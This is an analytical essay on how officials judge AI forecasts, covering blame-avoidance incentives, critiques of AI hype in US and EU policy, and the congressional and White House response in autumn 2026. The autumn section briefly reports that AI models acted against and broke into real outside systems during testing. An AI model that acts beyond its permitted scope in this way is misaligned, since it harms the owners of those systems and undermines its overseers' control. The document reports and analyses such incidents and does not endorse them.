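Officials also risk blame for a false alarm, which can deter them from acting on what they expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator thinks there is a 40% chance that agents will do most office work by 2030. A retraining programme would cost the country $1 billion now and save $5 billion if the agents arrive, so its expected net benefit is 0.4 × 5 − 1, or $1 billion. But if she champions the programme and the agents don't come, her opponents will blame her for the waste, which she counts as a loss of 3 to her career. If she does nothing and they do come, she loses only 1, because 99 other senators share the blame. Her expected loss is therefore 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, if she acts, and 0.4 ×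 1, or 0.4, if she waits. An observer who saw her do nothing might wrongly conclude that she expected slow progress.

### The charge that officials believe too much

Other critics think officials are too ready to believe the industry. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy (2023) noted that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had begun to speak of "superintelligent" AI after meeting AI company chiefs. O'Shaughnessy argued that people who spoke this way were assuming a recent trend would continue, and that leaders were poorly equipped to judge whether it would.

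O'Shaughnessy worried most that officials would neglect the problems of existing AI. When Sam Altman proposed licences for powerful AI to the Senate in 2023, he said they were not meant for the capabilities of current models. Senators praised his candour, and he avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright in the products OpenAI was already selling. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated that year also covered only models more powerful than any then available. O'Shaughnessy also feared that belief in imminent superintelligence would push officials towards extreme measures against China and move decisions into security forums that exclude civil rights groups.

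Salvaggio (2025) made a similar criticism in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Tech Policy Press), citing the AAAI survey. He thinks politicians with no immediate solution to complex problems may crave the one AI companies are selling, and may put off energy and climate decisions in the hope that AGI will make them easier.

Salvaggio also examined a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. Their description of AGI shifted from a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer to one that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that the second description would include an automatic telephone switchboard. So an official who says AGI is coming soon may not be making a specific forecast.

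European leaders have made bolder statements. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the Commission expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, rather than around 2050 as people had once expected. Tech Policy Press' *AI hype is steering EU policy off course* criticizes her for giving no evidence. It makes the same criticism of Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, who endorsed the head of Nvidia, a company that sells AI chips, and said that machines now surpassed human intelligence.

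The complaint about evidence is fair, since the Commission can afford to employ people to check such claims. But von der Leyen's forecast now looks less reckless. By 2026 the best models could solve mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days, though they still made mistakes on picture puzzles that people find easy, and her wording is vague enough to be consistent with both.

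O'Shaughnessy's technical doubts have held up less well than his point about neglect. He suggested that further gains might require new breakthroughs, but in the three years since, agents have gone from handling tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours. The leading models now on sale are all more powerful than the best models of 2023, so commitments that he thought covered only hypothetical systems would, on their original terms, cover these models. His point about neglect holds up better because legislators who work on superintelligence have less time for privacy, however fast AI advances.

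Officials who can't check claims about AI may believe a sales pitch for a product that doesn't work and dismiss an accurate forecast about agents. In the security survey, respondents who complained that their colleagues were behind also complained that the government relied on vendors whose claims it couldn't check.

### Autumn 2026

By the end of summer 2026, officials could draw on reported incidents as well as forecasts. In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that models had acted against real outside systems during testing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and that a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records.

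The reaction was much louder after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and some of his colleagues publicly backed his warning. The next day, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of racing blindly to be first to build a "death machine", as VandeHei and Allen report. Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, were calling for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). They proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a special session of Congress and a new select committee.

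Congressional leaders showed little urgency. The House planned to sit for only four more days before the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a narrow bill on data centres but gave no sign of a wider push to regulate AI, and many Democrats talked of acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. This lawmaker still supported a select committee, because it would save their staff from learning about AI in depth.

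Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were Ajeya Cotra, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

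The White House could act without waiting for Congress. On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

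New forecasts probably didn't cause the reaction in Congress, because Dario Amodei and others had given similar warnings for years. Several of the members who spoke up first, including Sanders, Murphy, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, were among the 20 or so whom *What Washington Says About AGI* had already identified. The alarm also spread beyond that group, to Cruz.

The effects of incidents and public pressure are harder to separate. The break-ins had led mainly to letters and requests for information, while Coxon's post reached a huge audience eight weeks before an election. The bill Johnson scheduled concerned data centres, which were already unpopular with voters. This suggests public attention influenced Congress more than the incidents did, though the post might have had much less effect if models hadn't already broken into real systems.

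The White House's motives are even less clear. Trump had ordered some extra oversight of AI companies months earlier, and in September the heads of the labs were asking for a slowdown. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* argued that a controlled slowdown would preserve the leading labs' advantage and let them concentrate on profitable products just as they prepared to sell shares, though it also warned against dismissing the safety concerns. The accord may therefore reflect what companies wanted as much as what officials had come to believe.

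The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that an executive order had told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, without changing the legal definition. Officials' use of the term therefore doesn't show what they expect of AI.

The timetable is better evidence of urgency. The companies had about three months to hire auditors, while the EU spent more than three years on its AI Act. But voluntary commitments take less time than laws, and the White House had also used them in 2023. Safety teams and auditors would also be useful whether agents' time horizons doubled every four months or every four years. The Sanders bill does imply a belief that superintelligence could come soon, since a ban would not otherwise be urgent. But Sanders had proposed a ban before Coxon resigned, so his bill isn't evidence that the events of September changed his view of how fast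 AI is advancing.
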